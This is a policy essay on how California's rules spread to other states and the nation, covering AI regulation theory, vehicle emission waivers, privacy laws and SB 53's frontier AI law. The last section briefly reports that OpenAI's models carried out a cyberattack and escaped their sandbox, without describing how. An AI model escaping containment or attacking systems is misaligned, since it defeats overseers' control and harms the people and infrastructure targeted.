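Published safety reports spread most easily, because once a developer posts one online for Californians, anyone can read it. The safety practices behind the report may not spread as easily. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* predicts that they will spread, because companies are unlikely to keep different safety practices in different states. That is plausible for tests on a model that a company sells everywhere, but less so for safeguards it can switch on by location.

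Governments can also stop their own rules from spreading. If a state required that AI systems for its residents be trained only on local data, companies would have to make a separate version for that state, and few customers elsewhere would want it.

### The 2022 predictions

Siegmann and Anderljung applied their framework to the EU's AI Act while it was still a proposal. They expected some of its rules to spread de facto and others to stay in Europe:

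| Subject of the EU rule | Prediction for de facto spread | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI in medical devices and other products under EU safety law | Likely, if the requirements are new | Medical device companies tend to make one product for the world |
| Software for hiring, firing and assigning work | Plausible | Depends on whether buyers see EU rules as a sign of quality |
| General-purpose models | Likely for some | Compliance may require changes to training |
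| Government uses and credit scoring | Unlikely | Markets are mostly national or regional |
| Notices that people are dealing with AI | Weak, unless customers come to expect them | Companies can show notices only in Europe |
| Bans on certain uses | Mostly unlikely | A ban removes a product from one market and requires no new version |

They thought de jure spread was also likely for parts of the Act. They doubted the US government would copy it directly, but thought California plausibly could. If enough states adopted such rules, companies might lobby for a similar federal law.

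Josephson used Bradford's five conditions to predict which California AI rules would spread de facto. He gave rough probabilities for three kinds of rule:

- about 80 percent for rules on training data
- about 80 percent for rules based on risk, like those in the EU's proposal
- about 20 percent for rules that apply once a model's training uses more than a set amount of computing power.

The training data rule Josephson imagined would require safety features in any model trained on Californians' personal information. People rarely say where they live when they post online, so a developer couldn't reliably remove Californians' information from its data. Moving to another state wouldn't help, because the data would still include that information. Josephson concluded that developers would build one compliant model.

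But the forecast may be too high. Training triggers the rule, but the rule requires only safety features, which a developer might be able to add late and only for users in California. The state would also have difficulty enforcing the rule against a company that never offered its model there, because the Constitution limits a state's power to regulate conduct elsewhere.

#### Why Josephson expected computing rules to stay in California

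Josephson thought a rule based on computing power would meet three of the five conditions. California's market was large enough, the state could create an agency to enforce the rule, and developers couldn't escape it by moving, as long as it covered every model offered in California. A rule covering only models trained in the state would be easy to avoid by training elsewhere. In 2022 Google listed no data centers in California but had two in neighboring Nevada.

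Josephson saw problems with the other two conditions. After about an hour of searching, he had found no serious public discussion of limits based on model size, so he saw no demand for strict standards. He also thought developers could split the product cheaply, because they routinely save copies of a model, called snapshots, during training. In California, a company could offer a weaker snapshot that fell below the threshold, and it could sell the finished model elsewhere.

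Lack of public demand is no longer an obstacle. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers developers based on a computing threshold, as do other states' frontier laws.

The snapshot argument is incomplete too, because it leaves lost sales out of the cost of keeping two versions. Saving a snapshot is nearly free, but a developer that sold Californians a weaker model would lose customers if its rivals offered their best models there. Josephson suggested that a company could present the weaker model as a commitment to safety, but business customers might still switch.

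The snapshot would also work less well against a law like SB 53, which applies to companies that train models above the threshold. A company that sold only a snapshot in California would still have trained the larger model, so it would still have a frontier developer's duties. To avoid them, it would have to keep all its training below the threshold. Brookings reports that some observers worry companies will do this.

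### Doubts about the theory

Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, expected the AI Act to have a global impact but only a limited Brussels effect. SNV, a German think tank, invited him to debate the question with Anderljung, but their views overlapped. Engler thought online platforms such as LinkedIn would probably apply the EU's rules everywhere, because running separate algorithms for recommending job candidates would be costly. Siegmann and Anderljung also thought this likely where the rules required deep changes to the system.

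Later work on the EU has been more skeptical. *The Brussels Side-Effect* (Almada and Radu, 2024) warned that the AI Act could reduce the global reach of EU policy. *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* (Almada, 2025) found good reasons to doubt that the Act would become a global standard as the EU's privacy law had. *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) found the effect less apparent for AI than for online shopping and social media. These are early judgments because, as *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* points out, much of the Act's implementation is unfinished.

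Doubts about whether EU rules will spread apply only partly to California. The EU influences American developers mainly because they want to sell in Europe. Several leading developers are based in California, so the state can also regulate what they do there.

A bigger weakness is the shortage of measurements. Bradford built the five conditions largely from cases in which companies had visibly changed their behavior or clearly had not. Testing the theory requires checking what companies do in places where a rule doesn't apply. Siegmann and Anderljung cite one such study, a 2019 Princeton thesis. It found that only 58 percent of popular websites offered Americans both the right to delete their data and the right to take it to another service, even though the EU privacy law that grants these rights is one of the strongest examples of the Brussels effect.

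A 2018 California law requires some bots on large websites to disclose that they are bots. Some commentators expected it to produce a California effect, but when Siegmann and Anderljung looked four years later, they found no published evaluation of whether it had.

### Whether spread is desirable

Josephson calls the California effect a "force-multiplier" because advocates can change products nationwide by persuading one legislature, which is easier than persuading Congress. Opponents object to this nationwide reach. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told Reason that states are useful places to experiment only while the effects stay inside them. As an example of effects that don't, he said California's rules on automated decisions force companies to redesign products nationwide.

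His objection is strongest when splitting a product by state would be very expensive, because people in other states then get a product shaped by a legislature they didn't elect. If splitting costs little, a company that applies California's rule everywhere does so by choice. Bradford takes no position on whether strict rules are desirable. Under her theory, a costly or badly designed rule can spread just as a good one can if companies can't avoid it.

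## Vehicle emissions and California's federal waiver

About 40 percent of new cars and light trucks in the United States are registered in places that follow at least some of California's emission standards. No other state's product rules have spread so far by such a clear legal route. But Congress created that route, and the federal government has been closing it since 2025.

### How the Clean Air Act works

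The Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, deals with state vehicle standards in three steps:

1. Section 209(a) forbids states, cities and counties to set emission standards for new motor vehicles. This is express preemption.
2. Section 209(b) lets California ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a waiver, which lifts the ban for a particular set of California standards.
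3. Section 177 lets other states adopt California's standards once EPA has granted the waiver.

The ban in section 209(a) can cover rules for vehicle buyers as well as manufacturers. An air quality agency in the Los Angeles area once required operators of local vehicle fleets to buy cleaner vehicles, and in 2004 the Supreme Court held that this counted as enforcing an emission standard.

The waiver process favors California. The state first decides that its standards, taken together, protect public health at least as well as the federal ones. EPA then invites comments and must grant the waiver unless it finds that:

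- California's decision was arbitrary
- the state does not need its own standards "to meet compelling and extraordinary conditions"
- the standards are not feasible, given the available technology, time and cost.

A House committee wrote in 1977 that EPA could deny California a waiver only with "clear and compelling evidence" that the state had acted unreasonably, according to the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006).

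Other states can adopt California's standards without EPA's approval, but under section 177, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *New motor vehicle emission standards in nonattainment areas*, their standards must be "identical to the California standards for which a waiver has been granted". They must also have a federally approved air quality plan and adopt the standards at least two years before the model year begins.

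#### Example: Oregon wants cleaner cars

Suppose Oregon's legislators think the federal standards are too weak and California's are slightly too strict. They can only leave the federal standards in place or copy California's exactly.

In 1990 Congress also barred other states from doing anything, including adding their own requirements, that would create a "third vehicle", a car that differs from both the California and federal versions.

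### Why Congress singled out California

Congress first authorized federal emission standards for cars in 1965. James Quigley, a federal health official, told senators that if you were a manufacturer trying to satisfy Delaware, Maryland and Pennsylvania separately, you would "go out of your mind." By 1967 California had its own standards, and several states were preparing to follow. Carmakers asked for a single national standard, and Congress responded by preempting state standards.

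California's members of Congress won an exception. They argued that the state had unusually bad air pollution and had been regulating cars since 1957, almost a decade before the federal government began to develop a program. Supporters also saw California as a place to test pollution controls, and Senator George Murphy expected the whole country to benefit from the tests.

The statute covers any state that had adopted its own standards before March 30, 1966. It doesn't name California, but only California qualified. According to a Senate report, one exception would not disrupt the industry much, because companies would face "only one potential variation".

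Congress added section 177 in 1977 because many states were struggling to meet federal deadlines for cleaner air. The House committee thought letting other states copy California's standards would cost carmakers little, since they already had to build cars for California.

Ohio and other states later argued that Congress could not constitutionally give California a power that other states lack. The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, rejected the argument in April 2024, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case that December.

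### How far the standards spread

EPA granted nearly all of California's waiver requests. By 2025 the state had received more than 100 waivers for new and amended standards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025). The report lists one denial, in 2008, and one withdrawal, in 2019. The National Research Council also lists several requests that EPA rejected in whole or in part in the early 1970s.

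Seventeen states and the District of Columbia had adopted some of California's standards by 2025. California estimates that, together with California itself, they accounted for 39.7 percent of new light-duty vehicle registrations and 25.4 percent of new heavy-duty registrations.

Fewer states adopted California's strictest rules, the Advanced Clean Cars II program, which required carmakers to sell a rising share of zero-emission cars, reaching 100 percent by 2035. The states that opted in made up about 30 percent of the US market, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program.

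All of this is de jure spread. There is weaker evidence that carmakers chose to apply the rules everywhere. Even in Vogel's 1990 example, cars changed nationwide because Congress required it.

Carmakers could also make two versions of a vehicle. When Congress banned a "third vehicle", the lawmakers who negotiated the final text described the other two as a California vehicle and a "49-state Federal vehicle". A federal appeals court wrote in 1996 that manufacturers faced "two regulatory standards" instead of the 51 they had feared or the one they had wanted. In Siegmann and Anderljung's terms, companies could afford to keep two versions.

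A sales quota for electric cars is even easier to confine to certain states, because a company can meet it by selling more electric cars in California without changing what it sells in Texas. The technology may still spread to other states. *Crippled by the CRA?* (Graham 2025) describes California's zero-emission program, which dates from 1990, as a way to stimulate innovation.

States that copied California's standards also had to wait for EPA, because neither they nor California can enforce a standard until EPA grants California a waiver. In August 1990, California asked for a waiver for its new onboard diagnostic rules, which covered cars from the 1994 model year on. EPA granted it in October 1996.

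### The dispute over greenhouse gases

For several decades few people challenged California's special status, until in 2002 it became the first state to pass a law requiring cuts in greenhouse gases from new cars. Smog is a local problem and California's is severe, but greenhouse gases mix throughout the atmosphere, so it is harder to argue that California has "compelling and extraordinary conditions" of its own.

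EPA's answer has depended on who was president:

| Year | EPA's decision on California's greenhouse gas standards for cars | President |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Refused a waiver | George W. Bush |
| 2009 | Granted it | Barack Obama |
| 2013 | Granted one for newer standards, Advanced Clean Cars I | Barack Obama |
| 2019 | Withdrew the part of the 2013 waiver covering greenhouse gases | Donald Trump |
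| 2022 | Restored it | Joe Biden |

Sources: Congressional Research Service; Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program.

Each reversal also affected the states that had copied the standards, because they can enforce only what California has a waiver for.

### How Congress canceled three waivers

In 2025 the Trump administration tried using the Congressional Review Act, a more lasting method than withdrawing waivers. The 1996 law lets Congress cancel a federal agency's rule by passing a resolution that the president signs. The resolution needs only a simple majority in the Senate, while most legislation needs 60 votes. An agency can't later reissue a canceled rule in substantially the same form, so a future president could not easily restore it.

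In February 2025 the EPA sent Congress three waivers granted under President Biden. They covered California's Advanced Clean Cars II program, its requirement for sales of zero-emission trucks, and its limits on nitrogen oxides from heavy trucks.

The Congressional Review Act lets Congress overturn federal agency rules, so Congress could use it against a waiver only if the waiver is a rule. Federal law distinguishes a rule, which sets policy for the future, from an order, which settles a particular matter, such as an application for a license.

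The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which advises Congress on whether the Congressional Review Act applies, had concluded in 2023 that a waiver is an order rather than a rule. It reasoned that EPA had considered one state's request on particular facts and given it a form of permission. GAO added that even if a waiver were a rule, the Act would exempt it because it applies to a single named party. EPA itself had held for decades that waivers were not rules.

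GAO repeated its view in March 2025, and the Senate Parliamentarian, who advises senators on procedure, reportedly agreed in April. The Senate usually follows the Parliamentarian's advice, but according to the National Law Review, it voted to overturn the ruling and then passed the resolutions. Trump signed all three on June 12, 2025.

California and ten other states sued the same day, arguing that the federal government had violated federalism and the separation of powers. They filed an amended complaint in October 2025, according to Nelson Mullins' *Proceed With Caution* (2025). The case was still pending in November 2026.

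California has a difficult case because the resolutions are now law. Congress could have canceled the waivers through an ordinary statute, so the state is objecting largely to the faster procedure Congress used, and judges may be reluctant to rule on how the Senate applies its own rules.

### The second group of waivers

On June 12, 2026, a year after Trump signed the resolutions, EPA sent Congress four more waiver decisions, including the 2009, 2013 and 2022 decisions on greenhouse gases and a waiver for lawn and garden equipment. Canceling these decisions would effectively end greenhouse gas regulation of vehicles in California and the states that follow it, according to the Harvard program.

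EPA now argued that the waivers were rules because they had national effects. DieselNet's *US EPA sends four California waivers to Congress for potential repeal* summarizes the argument that the waivers give the standards of California and the states that copy it the force of federal law. EPA was therefore using the California effect as a reason to repeal the waivers. But other states decide for themselves whether to copy California, and in 1993 EPA had concluded that it could not consider such copying when it ruled on a waiver.

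California sued again ten days later. EPA replied that the Congressional Review Act bars courts from reviewing the matter (Law360's *EPA Says Calif. Can't Stop Congress From Reviewing Waivers*).

On September 2, Judge Beryl Howell sided with California in a preliminary ruling and ordered EPA to undo the step as far as it could. She reasoned that if EPA had reclassified the waivers as rules, that was a new decision a court could review, and if it had not, its administrator had mislabeled them in reports to Congress (Mindock, 2026, *A federal judge just suggested that EPA’s Zeldin may have misled Congress*). Howell accused EPA of asking the court to engage in "Orwellian doublethink" (Shepardson, 2026, *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*).

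The administration appealed on September 15. By then Howell had also ruled that EPA had improperly sent Congress California's rules for ocean-going ships and harbor craft (Shepardson (2026), in *Trump administration appeals ruling blocking EPA from sending California auto emissions rules*).

Senior Republican senators asked the appeals court on November 4 to overturn the September 2 ruling, arguing that Howell had usurped Congress's authority over its own procedures. The Senate had not voted on the four waivers, and officials said it had effectively run out of time to use the fast procedure (Shepardson, 2026, *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*).

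| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| What the waivers cover | Zero-emission car sales, zero-emission truck sales, nitrogen oxides from trucks | Greenhouse gases from cars (three decisions), lawn and garden equipment |
| EPA sent them to Congress | February 2025 | June 2026 |
| Result in Congress | Canceled in June 2025 | No Senate vote |
| Position in court in November 2026 | California's suit pending | Preliminary win for California, on appeal |
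| Source | Harvard program; Shepardson | Harvard program; Shepardson |

### The repeal of the endangerment finding

EPA has also dropped its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. In 2009 it found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, which required it to regulate them in new vehicles. It rescinded this "endangerment finding" and all the standards on February 12, 2026. EPA now says the Clean Air Act doesn't let it regulate pollutants that lack direct local or regional effects, and that emissions from new American vehicles are too small to matter.

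A coalition including Massachusetts and California challenged the repeal in March. The case was still pending on November 19, according to *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (Jones, 2026).

The repeal probably doesn't free other states to write their own standards. Section 209(a) bars states from adopting "any standard relating to the control of emissions" from new vehicles, and its wording doesn't require EPA to have set a limit for the same pollutant. States could argue that EPA can't block their limits on greenhouse gases if it has no power to regulate those gases itself, but they would have to persuade a court.

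The Justice Department has also challenged California's standards under the Energy Policy and Conservation Act. In March 2026 it sued the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air pollution agency, arguing that the act preempts limits on carbon dioxide because they "relate to" fuel economy. If the courts accept that argument, a Clean Air Act waiver won't be enough to protect the limits.

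### What manufacturers did

Toyota, General Motors and other carmakers had lobbied for relief from California's rules before Congress canceled the first waivers. After the cancellation, CARB adopted emergency rules in September 2025 that let manufacturers meet older state standards while the litigation continues. It made those rules permanent in March 2026.

In the 2023 Clean Truck Partnership, major truck manufacturers agreed to meet California's standards whatever happened in court or in federal law, in return for more flexibility in how they complied. The agreement looked like a way to keep a rule in force without a waiver.

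The agreement held for about two years. In August 2025, two months after Trump signed the resolutions, Daimler, International, Paccar and Volvo sued to get out of it. California sued the four companies in state court that October, but days later a federal judge temporarily barred the state from enforcing the agreement. The state case has been on hold since March 2026.

Carmakers have also changed their position on federal standards. In 2024 Ford and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group, asked to join a lawsuit to defend EPA's emission standards for model years 2027 to 2032. In June 2026 automakers urged a court not to reinstate Biden-era climate standards. They warned of "drastic actions", including limits on sales of gasoline cars, if the court reinstated them (Guillén (2026), in *Automakers urge court not to reinstate Biden climate standards*).

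These moves count against the idea that companies defend a strict rule once they have paid to meet it. They are evidence of what manufacturers want from governments, but they don't show which cars the companies have built since. A company may lobby against a quota and still sell many electric cars because customers want them.

The changes have left companies unsure what they have to do. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) told clients in June that CARB had repealed some rules entirely and was enforcing others despite pending lawsuits. CARB plans to develop replacement rules by summer 2027, according to *California sets timeline for developing post-Trump vehicle emission rules* (Nieves, 2025).

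### How far the comparison with AI goes

Federal law preempts state vehicle emissions standards by default, but no federal statute does the same to state AI laws. California therefore didn't need a waiver for SB 53, and there is no waiver for a new president to withdraw. Opponents can't use the Congressional Review Act against SB 53 either, because the Act covers the actions of federal agencies, not state laws. To override SB 53, Congress would have to pass an ordinary statute, which would normally need 60 votes in the Senate.

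States that want to follow California on AI can also change what they copy. This makes copying easier, because a legislature can leave out any part of California's law it dislikes. But it gives developers less protection than carmakers have had, because no rule bars states from creating a "third" version. Carmakers have never had to meet more than two sets of emission standards for new vehicles, while AI developers could face many sets of rules.

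The history of California's vehicle emissions waiver would be a much closer parallel for AI if Congress preempted state AI laws and let a federal agency grant exceptions. Each state's rules would then depend on who ran the agency, as California's greenhouse gas standards for cars have since 2008.

Preemption can also outlast the federal rules that justified it. Congress preempted state car standards in 1967 because it expected uniform federal standards to replace them. EPA has now repealed the federal greenhouse gas standards, but section 209(a), the preemption provision, is still in force.

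## Privacy law and the partial copying of California

A state that wants California's car standards has to copy them exactly, but it can adapt California's privacy laws however it likes. Every state followed California in passing a law on data breaches. About half have also passed a general privacy law, but nearly all of those states started from a text that technology companies preferred to California's.

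### The data breach law

California passed the first American law on data breach notices in 2002, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's letter to Congress, *H.R. 8413, The SECURE Data Act* (2026). If someone steals unencrypted records containing, for example, names and Social Security numbers, the organization that held them must tell the Californians affected.

The law drew national attention in February 2005, when ChoicePoint, a company that sold personal data, admitted that criminals had gained access to its records. ChoicePoint first notified about 35,000 people in California, the only state that required such notice. Officials elsewhere protested, and the company then notified roughly 110,000 people in other states.

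ChoicePoint knew where people lived, so it could easily notify only Californians of its breach. But once it had told them, the breach was public, and the company couldn't easily justify keeping quiet about it elsewhere. Other legislatures soon began passing their own breach laws, and in 2018 Alabama became the last state to do so. The deadlines and the kinds of data covered vary, but every state's law requires telling people about a breach, a duty that is short enough to copy and hard to oppose in public.

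### The California Consumer Privacy Act

In June 2018 California passed the first general consumer privacy law in the country, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA). Legislators rushed it through in about a week so that the sponsors of a ballot measure on the same subject would withdraw their measure. The CCPA lets people find out what personal information a business holds about them, make the business delete it, and stop the business from selling it.

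In November 2020 voters approved Proposition 24, which added a right to correct wrong information and created the California Privacy Protection Agency to enforce the law.

Other states began to follow California in 2021. JD Supra's *A New Era of Comprehensive Privacy Laws* (2026) lists the laws that states passed from 2023 to 2025, and Codamail's *US State Privacy Laws* (2026) gives the signing dates of the newest ones.

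| Year | States that passed a general privacy law | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | California | 1 |
| 2021 | Colorado, Virginia | 3 |
| 2022 | Connecticut, Utah | 5 |
| 2023 | Delaware, Florida, Indiana, Iowa, Montana, Oregon, Tennessee, Texas | 13 |
| 2024 | Kentucky, Maryland, Minnesota, Nebraska, New Hampshire, New Jersey, Rhode Island | 20 |
| 2025 | None | 20 |
| 2026 | Alabama, Louisiana, Oklahoma, Vermont | 24 |

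The four newest laws take effect in 2027 or 2028. Some counts of these state laws are lower because they leave out Florida's, which applies only to companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. Massachusetts may be next. Its House voted 146 to 0 for a privacy bill in June, according to WBUR's *Mass. House unanimously passes data privacy bill* (2026). The state had not enacted a law by mid-October, when Suresh (2026), in *To maximize consumer protection*, urged legislators to let people sue over violations.

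### The Virginia template

Most of these states did not start from the CCPA. Caitriona Fitzgerald, deputy director of the privacy group EPIC, told a House subcommittee that technology companies had drafted the model that many states follow (*Testimony of Caitriona Fitzgerald*, 2026). The model first appeared in a 2019 Washington State bill, which did not pass. A technology industry lobbyist then encouraged a Virginia lawmaker to introduce a similar bill, which Virginia adopted in 2021.

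Privacy lawyers still call the model the Washington Privacy Act framework, although Washington never enacted it. It divides companies into "controllers", which decide how to use personal data, and "processors", which handle data for them. Those terms come from the EU's privacy law rather than California's.

Both states let people see, correct and delete their data, get a copy of it, and opt out of its sale and of targeted advertising. They differ on other points:

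| | California | Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | Residents, including employees and job applicants | Residents, but not in their role as employees or job applicants |
| Companies covered | Those with more than about $27 million in yearly revenue, data on 100,000 people or households, or half their revenue from selling or sharing data | Those with data on 100,000 residents, or on 25,000 if more than half their revenue comes from selling data |
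| Who enforces it | The privacy agency and the attorney general | The attorney general, who must first give a company 30 days to fix the problem |
| Private lawsuits | Only over data breaches | None |
| What counts as a sale | Exchanging data for money or anything else of value | Exchanging data for money |
| How people opt out of sales | Company by company, or with one browser setting | Company by company |
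| Sensitive data, such as health or religion | People can tell a company to limit its use | The company needs consent first |

The definition of a sale matters because websites often give data to advertising companies in return for services. Under Virginia's definition, a site that receives no money for the data has not sold it.

### Did most states copy a weaker law?

Fitzgerald reported that Virginia's law received an F in a scorecard by two advocacy groups, EPIC and the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, and that industry lobbyists then promoted it in other states. Whitney Westerfield, a Republican state senator in Kentucky who had introduced a stronger bill, said in 2024 that many people had demanded the bill not advance, and he named the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce, AT&T and Amazon.

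EPIC campaigns for strict privacy laws, and its grades reflect those priorities, but the evidence supports it on enforcement. As of April 2026, California's was the only general state privacy law that let individuals sue at all, according to *Contextualizing the Proposed SECURE Data Act in the State Privacy Landscape*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

Virginia's text is stricter than California's on sensitive data, since it requires consent where California lets people object afterward. But Virginia's definition of biometric data broadly exempts photos, video and audio, so a shop that identifies customers from camera footage could argue that it doesn't need their consent.

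Many states also strengthened the template:

- Eleven states besides California now require companies to honor a browser setting that opts people out of data sales.
- Delaware, Maryland, Minnesota and Oregon let people ask which outside companies, or at least which kinds of company, receive their data.
- Maryland limits companies to collecting what they reasonably need for the product a customer requested, and bans the sale of sensitive data.

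Maryland took its limit on data collection from a federal bill that Congress never passed. Virginia has since banned the sale of some kinds of sensitive data.

Good evidence supports the claim that most states started from a weaker text, but the claim describes their current laws less accurately. FPF finds the narrowest versions in states such as Iowa, Utah, Tennessee, Kentucky and Alabama. Lobbyists can ask for changes to each of the dozens of definitions, exemptions and duties in a general privacy law, whereas the breach law had much less for them to rewrite.

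Copying also continues after a state passes its first privacy law. California's Delete Act covers data brokers, which are companies that trade in the data of people who aren't their customers. It created a tool that lets people ask every registered broker to delete their information with a single request. More than 280,000 Californians signed up within a few months of the tool's launch in January 2026, and legislators in eight other states considered similar bills this year.

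### Did companies give everyone California's rights?

State privacy laws apply to companies that do business in the state or collect data about its residents, wherever the companies are based, according to *U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026), a guide by the training company TeachPrivacy. But the laws give rights only to residents, so a company can delete a Californian's data on request and refuse the same request from someone in Ohio.

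Some companies did not make that distinction. Microsoft announced in November 2019 that it would honor the CCPA's main rights for customers throughout the United States. It had already extended many of the rights in the EU's privacy law to customers worldwide, so the extra cost was probably small. A company that handles deletion requests by hand has more reason to honor them only where state law requires it.

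One company's promise is weak evidence of de facto spread. Many of the websites examined in the Princeton thesis on EU privacy rights did not offer Americans both rights.

Browser opt-out signals are better evidence of spread, at least for the technology. A user turns on a setting once, and the browser tells each website not to sell that person's data. Fitzgerald testified that browsers and websites had already built what they needed to send and recognize these signals because state laws required companies to honor them. The testimony doesn't establish that websites obey signals from states with no such law, and websites can estimate a visitor's location and ignore those signals.

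Starting January 1, 2027, California will require browser makers to offer Californians the opt-out signal. Browser makers will probably find it simpler to include the setting for everyone than to check where each user lives. If so, people in Ohio will also be able to send the signal, but Ohio law won't require anyone to honor it.

### The federal bills of 2022, 2024 and 2026

Congress has considered three major privacy bills since 2022, and each would have replaced many state laws with a national standard. Each bill has prompted disputes over how much state law it should preempt and whether individuals should be able to sue companies for violating it.

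| | American Data Privacy and Protection Act (2022) | American Privacy Rights Act (2024) | SECURE Data Act (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Bipartisan | Bipartisan | Republican sponsors only |
| Preemption | State privacy laws, with some exceptions | Very broad, including stronger state laws | Any state or local law that "relates to" its provisions |
| Private lawsuits | For court orders and actual damages | For court orders and actual damages | None |
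| Outcome | Passed a House committee, but got no floor vote | House committee canceled its vote | In committee |

The 2022 bill came closest to passing. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 53 to 2. Two California Democrats, Anna Eshoo and Nanette Barragán, voted against it, objecting that it would override their state's law. The bill's sponsors had tried to reassure California by letting its privacy agency enforce the federal standard. That September Nancy Pelosi, a San Francisco Democrat and then Speaker of the House, said the bill did not guarantee the same protections as California's laws. The House never voted on it.

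Another obstacle besides preemption was that Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, thought the bill's enforcement provisions were too weak.

**The 2024 bill** was a compromise between Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who chaired the House committee. Quinlan (2026), in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, reports that it would have preempted laws including Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which lets people sue over the collection of their fingerprints and face scans. House Republican leaders objected to letting individuals sue under the bill, and in June 2024 the committee canceled its vote shortly before the meeting. David Saunders, a privacy lawyer, told Quinlan that some earlier efforts had failed because lawmakers in California and other states opposed preemption.

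The SECURE Data Act, introduced in April 2026, dropped the compromise on lawsuits. All 11 of its sponsors are Republicans, according to LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026). One of them, Jay Obernolte, is from California, so the state's members of Congress are not united.

The bill would give people rights to see, correct and delete their data, which would be new for residents of the 26 states without a general privacy law. Gus Bilirakis, a Florida Republican who chairs the subcommittee, said at a June hearing that whether Americans have protection "depends entirely on which state they're in," according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026).

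The bill would mostly take rights away from Californians. Their privacy agency objects that it would end the one-step deletion tool, let companies charge for or ignore a person's privacy requests after the first two each year, and require only a study of opt-out signals. Companies would also get 45 days to fix any violation without penalty.

The preemption clause, quoted in Paul Weiss' *The SECURE Data Act*, covers any "State or political subdivision". That includes cities and counties, so Erie County's ban on collecting customers' biometric information could be at risk. The Supreme Court has read "related to" very broadly in other federal statutes. In the state attorneys general's letter *H.R. 8413, The SECURE Data Act* (2026), 18 state officials warned that the clause might even reach breach notice laws. FPF expects states and companies to fight over each law separately in court. It thinks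 the CCPA would be hard to preempt fully because it covers employee data, which the bill exempts.

The Virginia template is also used as an argument in Congress. Zweifel-Keegan and Botero report in *SECURE Data Act* that the bill's drafters defend not allowing private lawsuits by pointing out that the states' "consensus framework" doesn't allow them either. Fitzgerald answered that so many states adopted the framework because of lobbying, not because it protects consumers. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, signed the letter opposing the bill.

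More than twenty legislatures of different political leanings have passed laws like these, so politicians can agree on the template. But five states, including Virginia, passed amendments this year that added restrictions, according to Quinlan. A federal ceiling based on the narrower versions would stop states from adding more.

As states pass stricter laws, companies stand to gain more from federal preemption, and members of Congress from those states stand to lose more. EPIC supported the 2022 and 2024 bills despite their preemption clauses because it thought the bills' rules were mostly stronger than state law. It opposes the 2026 bill, which has weaker rules and preempts more state law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *US Chamber Statement for Record on the SECURE Data Act* argues that letting individuals sue has led to "abusive litigation" that mainly benefits lawyers.

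By late September the bill had little chance of passing this year. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, who runs IAPP's Washington office, told Quinlan that the likelihood was "vanishingly small". If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the bill would have to be reintroduced.

### Health privacy and other federal floors

Congress could also pass a privacy law that sets a floor, a minimum standard that states may exceed. The SECURE Data Act would instead set a ceiling, which states may not exceed.

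The health privacy rule under HIPAA, a 1996 federal law, limits how doctors, hospitals and health insurers share patients' information. A state law that conflicts with the rule still applies if it protects patients' privacy more strictly.

California used that freedom in 2013 to extend its medical privacy law to companies that offer software for storing medical information, such as an app that records a user's diabetes diagnosis. HIPAA generally doesn't apply to a fitness app that people choose to use on their own.

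#### Example: an app that records symptoms

Someone might use an app to record headaches and dizziness without having a diagnosis. Several states treat information about a health condition as sensitive, so a company there may need the user's consent before processing these records. The SECURE Data Act counts health information as sensitive only if it reveals a diagnosis.

Because the act is a ceiling rather than a floor, a court would probably find that those states' consent requirements "relate to" the act and strike them down. The company could then process the symptoms without asking, unless the user objected.

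Fitzgerald listed eight federal privacy laws that let states go further, including laws on video rentals, drivers' records and bank customers' data, and said that no wave of state laws had followed. One of the eight, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, is a poor example because Congress has barred states from regulating several of the subjects it covers. The other seven are better examples, but most cover a single industry or kind of record, so states have had less reason to add to them than they would have to add to a law covering nearly all consumer data.

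Supporters of a ceiling reply that a floor would leave companies with the differing state rules they have now. *The SECURE Data Act could reduce compliance costs and improve consistency*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, argues for a single standard. A floor stricter than most state laws would reduce the differences, because companies that met it would already satisfy most states. The SECURE Data Act is weaker than most state laws, so as a floor it would leave nearly all of them, and their differences, in place.

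## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI developers, spread to other states much faster than California's general privacy law did. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and by July 2026 New York and Illinois had adopted laws that share much of its text. After California passed its privacy law, nearly three years went by before another state passed one. It is easier to document the shared text than to show that these laws have changed how companies build AI. During SB 53's first year, a cyberattack by OpenAI's models exposed gaps in the law.

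### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047, which would have been the country's first AI safety law. According to Mission Local, it would have required frontier companies to:

- determine whether their products could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure
- have outside auditors check their safety practices every year
- maintain a kill switch.

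OpenAI's leaders opposed the bill. Eight California members of Congress wrote to Newsom that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical". Newsom vetoed it in late September 2024, arguing that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", as quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

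Newsom then convened a group of experts, which published its recommendations in June 2025. Wiener wrote SB 53 to put them into law. Legislative staff at the California State Assembly called the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach "very light-touch". It left out the earlier bill's requirements for audits and a kill switch. Lawmakers also dropped a provision that would have let the attorney general update the law's definitions by regulation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will recommend updates each year, which the legislature does not have to adopt.

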